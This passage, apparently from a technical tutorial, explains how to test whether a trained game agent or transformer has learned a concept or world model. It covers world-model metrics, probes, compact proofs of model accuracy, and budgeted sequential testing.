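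This copy still fails the pickaxe claim, which requires correct behaviour with all three materials, even though the probe succeeds. But the researcher can now predict that later copies will stop stacking bronze pickaxes once the pickaxes' position passes the agent's threshold. Suppose the position reaches 0.7 in the copy from 46 million steps, and the threshold is still 0.6. If that copy leaves bronze pickaxes unstacked, the agent had the information about bronze by 40 million steps and stacked correctly by 46 million. If it still stacks them, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, and the researcher has to look for another reason the agent stacks them.

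## Using structure to choose fewer and better tests

In the bronze example, a measurement inside the agent let the researcher predict the result of the next behavioural test. Each method can also reduce the work needed for the other. A symbolic model shows which situations are worth comparing, and knowledge of the agent's mechanism can make some tests unnecessary.

### Comparing histories

Suppose a new iron pickaxe can dig 100 more blocks and a nearly broken one only five. The invented agent needs no spare with either pickaxe for jobs of five blocks or fewer, so those jobs can't show whether it distinguishes the two. A job of six blocks can, because the agent needs a spare only if its pickaxe is nearly broken. A tester whose symbolic model tracks wear can work this out before running any tests. The tester can also use the model to identify differences that should not matter, such as whether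 the nearly broken pickaxe came from a chest or wore down in the agent's hands.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns both ideas into measures for networks that predict the next step in a sequence. It describes the world as a finite state machine. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a small threshold.

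For the compression measure, they take two histories that lead to the same state. The network should accept the same continuations after both, and the pair scores 0 if they find one that it accepts after only one of them. For the distinction measure, they take histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different states. Let $B$ be the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second at their last step. Then

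$$\text{recall}=\frac{|\{x\in B:\ \text{the network accepts } x \text{ after } s_1 \text{ but not after } s_2\}|}{|B|}.$$

They also report precision, the share of the continuations separated by the network that really do separate the two states.

These measures detect networks that a check of the next step would miss. One example uses a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where the players simply fill the board. A network that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. Its recall is zero for every pair of different positions. Complete test suites for state machines use the same idea, but Vafa and colleagues sample their pairs, so even a perfect score guarantees nothing about the pairs they didn't sample.

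### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if traffic changed street lengths, and a third from random walks. The researchers then added detours. At each step, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one with a fixed probability.

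| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 1% detours | Valid trips, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

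All three networks do well on the legal-turn test and the probe, but the new measures and the detours reveal differences between them. The shortest routes in the training data have about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, only about a third of trips should include one. The share of valid trips fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a trip invalid.

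Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each network's routes. The map from the random-walk network had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over one another. Adding random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's, produced a map much closer to the real one, so random errors alone did not explain the result. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

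### A good map that the network misreads

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk network and disagreed. They could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections they tested. They also changed the network's internal state so that it represented the taxi at an intersection one turn from its destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 sampled scenes, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

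They traced the illegal turns to a different problem, which is that the network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activation. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can become stronger and produce an illegal turn. The signal weakens most when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination.

The distance to the destination also affects the compression measure. When Beckmann and colleagues moved the destination further away without changing the route so far, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but they could still read the correct shared intersection after both histories in 99.8% of cases. So a low score doesn't show that the network confuses the two histories, because the continuation may be too hard. A tester should try short continuations before long ones to distinguish these explanations.

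The defence applies only to networks trained on random walks. In a network trained on shortest routes, the researchers could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections, so Vafa and colleagues' verdict looks right for that network. Even in the random-walk network, strengthening the correct position signal raised success on a test with deliberately unhelpful detours from 63.1% to only 71.9%.

The diagnosis is useful for choosing tests, however the argument about maps is resolved. Positions at least 60 moves into a trip and at least 20 from the destination make up 0.1% of the training data, so a tester sampling ordinary trips would rarely encounter one. A tester who knows where the signal weakens can start with those positions.

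### Testing what a network learns next

A symbolic model can also suggest what to teach a network in order to test it. Suppose a researcher trains a copy of the invented agent to put iron shovels in a red chest and dirt in a blue one, then gives it a bronze pickaxe. If the agent groups tools together, it should choose the red chest. The researcher repeats this with fresh copies and different assignments of items to chests.

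*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inductive bias probe, after the assumptions a learner uses to extend a few examples to new cases. It measures whether networks, after a little extra training, give the same answer for inputs in the same state and usually different answers for inputs in different states. Despite its name, the probe does not read the networks' internal states.

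Their main experiment used simulated planets. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict orbits from 10 million sequences, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new ones. The researchers then trained it to predict the force on each planet, which in Newton's theory is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three did not even include the distance. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly did recover Newton's law.

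However, a network can predict an orbit without using Newton's law, just as Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer with access to many past positions fits ellipses, but one limited to two positions develops a Newtonian model. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. The evidence for the Newtonian model comes from linear probes, so it is weaker than showing that the network uses forces. Still, it suggests that the earlier failure came partly from the training set-up and was not a general limit of transformers.

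Vafa and colleagues also found that networks trained on Othello tended to group different boards that had the same legal moves. The taxi network likewise has similar patterns of activation for intersections with the same legal turns. But Beckmann and colleagues could still tell those intersections apart, so such grouping doesn't rule out a detailed map.

The pickaxe claim is about a saved copy in its current state. This kind of test shows what that copy is ready to learn, so it can only supplement the battery.

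### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

Running a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, but usually takes far too much work. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of a network's mechanism to shorten the proof. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. This task has $64^4=16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs.

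The networks give larger numbers more weight and copy the numbers with the most weight. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so 40 outweighs 30 by more than 200,000 to 1. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

A proof can use this structure to check fewer inputs. For the input 10, 40, 25, 30, it is enough to check simpler inputs that have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number from the original, such as 10, 40, 10, 30 and 25, 40, 25, 30. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst-case error.

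| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use approximations as well | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder error limits | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees are lower limits, so the networks may be right on some or all of the 29.8% of inputs outside the guaranteed 70.2%. The proof is too short to rule out errors there. The guarantee is low partly because the proof adds worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of a network contributes 5 points to the right answer in case A and 0 in case B, while another contributes 0 in case A and 5 in case B. The total is always 5, but a proof that uses each part's worst case separately can guarantee only 0. The better proof in the table avoids some of this loss by moving the predictable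 part of one term into the other before taking the worst cases.

Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for networks that matched the simple description more closely. A better guarantee therefore also indicates a better explanation. But small errors compound when a proof combines several parts, which the researchers saw as a major obstacle. Their networks had one layer with 32 activations for each number, and they could feasibly run every case only for inputs of up to four numbers.

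Later work has extended the method without making it practical for large networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained guarantees for many small networks that combine elements of a mathematical group. The failed proofs were also informative, because many of the networks without guarantees did not fit the proposed mechanism. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tried to avoid writing each proof by hand. It used automatically extracted features of a language model with 33 million parameters, but got useful limits only for individual parts of layers. For the whole model, the errors were too large to guarantee anything.

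In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove more limited claims about larger networks. They look for a part of an image network that reproduces the whole network's output. They give both the same input and use a verification program to prove a limit on how much their outputs differ over a continuous range of images. Parts that earlier methods had found by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image.

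Earlier work had found that two components of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, both respond to repeated names. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that small changes to the input left the focus of one component the same in all 60 test sentences. For the other component, they could prove this for the same changes in only one sentence. These changes are much smaller than replacing a word, and for deeper layers the method relies partly on a sampled estimate of the error. Proofs of this kind are still far from covering every scene in a game.

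### From 1,200 tests to 20

In the larger pickaxe battery, six materials, four tool properties, five inventory situations and ten scenes made 1,200 combinations. Suppose a researcher proves that the invented agent's action depends only on the property $p$ and the inventory situation $i$. For every material $m$ and scene $s$,

$$a(m,p,i,s)=g(p,i).$$

The tester then needs only one test for each pair of $p$ and $i$, or $4\times5=20$ tests. Each test covers 60 combinations of material and scene. If the agent repairs a worn iron pickaxe from a chest in daylight, it must also repair a bronze one from a chest in the dark cave.

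A proof that material and scene have only a limited effect can also reduce the number of tests. Suppose the agent scores each action and takes the one with the highest score. If changing the material and scene can move any score by at most 0.3, the gap between the correct action and its nearest rival can shrink by at most 0.6. If that gap is larger than 0.6 in 18 of the 20 tests, the agent will choose correctly in those 18 whatever the material and scene. The tester has to run all 60 combinations only for the other two, so the total is $18+2\times60=138$ tests, still far below 1,200.

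The saving depends entirely on the proof. Suppose the researcher instead picks random pairs of combinations that differ only in material, scene or both, and checks that the agent acts the same way in each pair. If the agent fails in just one of the 1,200 combinations, a random pair includes it with probability

$$\frac{1}{20}\times\frac{2}{60}=\frac{1}{600}.$$

After 299 pairs, which take 598 runs, there is still a 61% chance that the researcher has missed the fault. A 95% chance of finding it requires 1,796 pairs, or 3,592 runs, about three times as many as testing every combination once. A researcher who checks independence by sampling therefore has to cover enough pairs instead of enough tests.

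A proof about a real agent would also have to cover every screen that counts as "the dark cave", and there are too many to list. The verification methods above handle continuous ranges of images, but someone still has to describe the range correctly. If the description leaves out torchlight, the proof doesn't cover caves lit by torches.

Even without a proof, internal measurements can reduce the number of tests needed to find a failure. The researcher can measure the agent's position along the Tool direction in all 60 combinations of material and scene, which takes much less time than playing each test to the end. The researcher should then start with the combinations closest to the agent's own threshold, which was 0.6 in the earlier example. Failures are more likely there, but that doesn't justify skipping the other combinations.

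### Working with a limited budget

Suppose the researcher can afford 1,000 runs of the invented agent and wants evidence on all four requirements of the pickaxe claim. One sensible order is:

1. Write down the claim, the scoring rule, the map class and the controls. Run the battery on the scripted agents to confirm that it separates the concept from the grey-head rule.
2. Test bronze pickaxes, grey ornaments and familiar iron pickaxes in ten scenes each (30 runs). These are the cases most likely to refute the claim.
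3. Compare 20 pairs of histories from the symbolic model, some that lead to the same state and some to different ones (40 runs).
4. Run the battery that covers every pair of values (60 runs).
5. Train the probe on recorded play and check it on items that were not in its training data. Use the readings to choose 100 more tests.
6. Spend the remaining 770 runs on swaps and their controls, starting with bronze pickaxes.

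Attempting a proof makes sense only if the relevant part of the network is small and someone needs to know that the agent always behaves correctly. Running all 1,200 combinations would exceed the budget and still give no direct evidence about which information the agent uses.

If the agent clearly fails step 2 but handles iron correctly, this copy does not satisfy the claim, and testing more cases won't change that. The researcher can move on to a later copy or use the remaining runs to find the cause. To answer Ruiz's question about timing with the fewest runs, the researcher can run step 2 on every saved copy and do the full check on the copies around the first one that passes. Later copies still need testing, because what an agent has learned can change again. In one language model, He and colleagues found that the smallest set of components sufficient for a task grew from two to three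 and then returned to two during training.

A researcher who keeps checking the results of the swaps and stops when they favour the claim will accept too many false claims. A rule used by He and colleagues remains valid however often the researcher looks. It compares how well two explanations predict the results so far: a mixture of possible mechanisms, chosen in advance, and the best explanation on which the claim is false. At a 5% error level, the researcher accepts the claim once the mixture makes the results at least 20 times as probable as the other explanation does.

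Suppose the claim is that swaps from bronze pickaxes have the predicted effect more than 95% of the time, and the mixture gives equal weight to every success rate from 0 to 1. After $n$ successes in a row, the rule is

$$\frac{1/(n+1)}{0.95^n}\ge20.$$

Satisfying this takes 158 successes, compared with 59 for a test whose length the researcher fixes in advance. In return, the researcher can continue after a failure, and with one failure can accept the claim after 210 pairs in total. The budget therefore covers the tests with bronze as the source and with bronze as the base, even with one failure in each, and leaves 350 runs for controls. Stone and iron would need further tests.

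The required number of pairs rises steeply as the true success rate approaches the threshold. He and colleagues found that halving the gap between the two roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Before testing, they registered claims about language models and the number of pairs they expected each claim to need. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims, and 89% fell within the predicted range for the number of pairs. If the budget runs out before the evidence is strong enough, the researcher should report the claim as undecided.

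Someone else can judge the result only if the report includes:

- the saved copy of the agent and the exact concept claim, including its reference for what counts as a tool
- every test, how the researcher chose it, and the results for each material, with conflict cases separate from the average
- the scores that the known shortcuts would get
- the map class, the controls and the number of maps or vocabularies the researcher tried
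- the rule for stopping, and any change to it after the first run
- each assumption that reduced the number of tests, and whether the researcher proved it, sampled it or took it for granted

The last item can change how a reader interprets the result. "Passed 20 of 20 tests, which cover 1,200 combinations" is a strong claim if the agent provably ignores material and scene. If the researcher checked this only on a sample of pairs, the report should give the number of pairs and say that the other 1,180 combinations had no complete test of their own.
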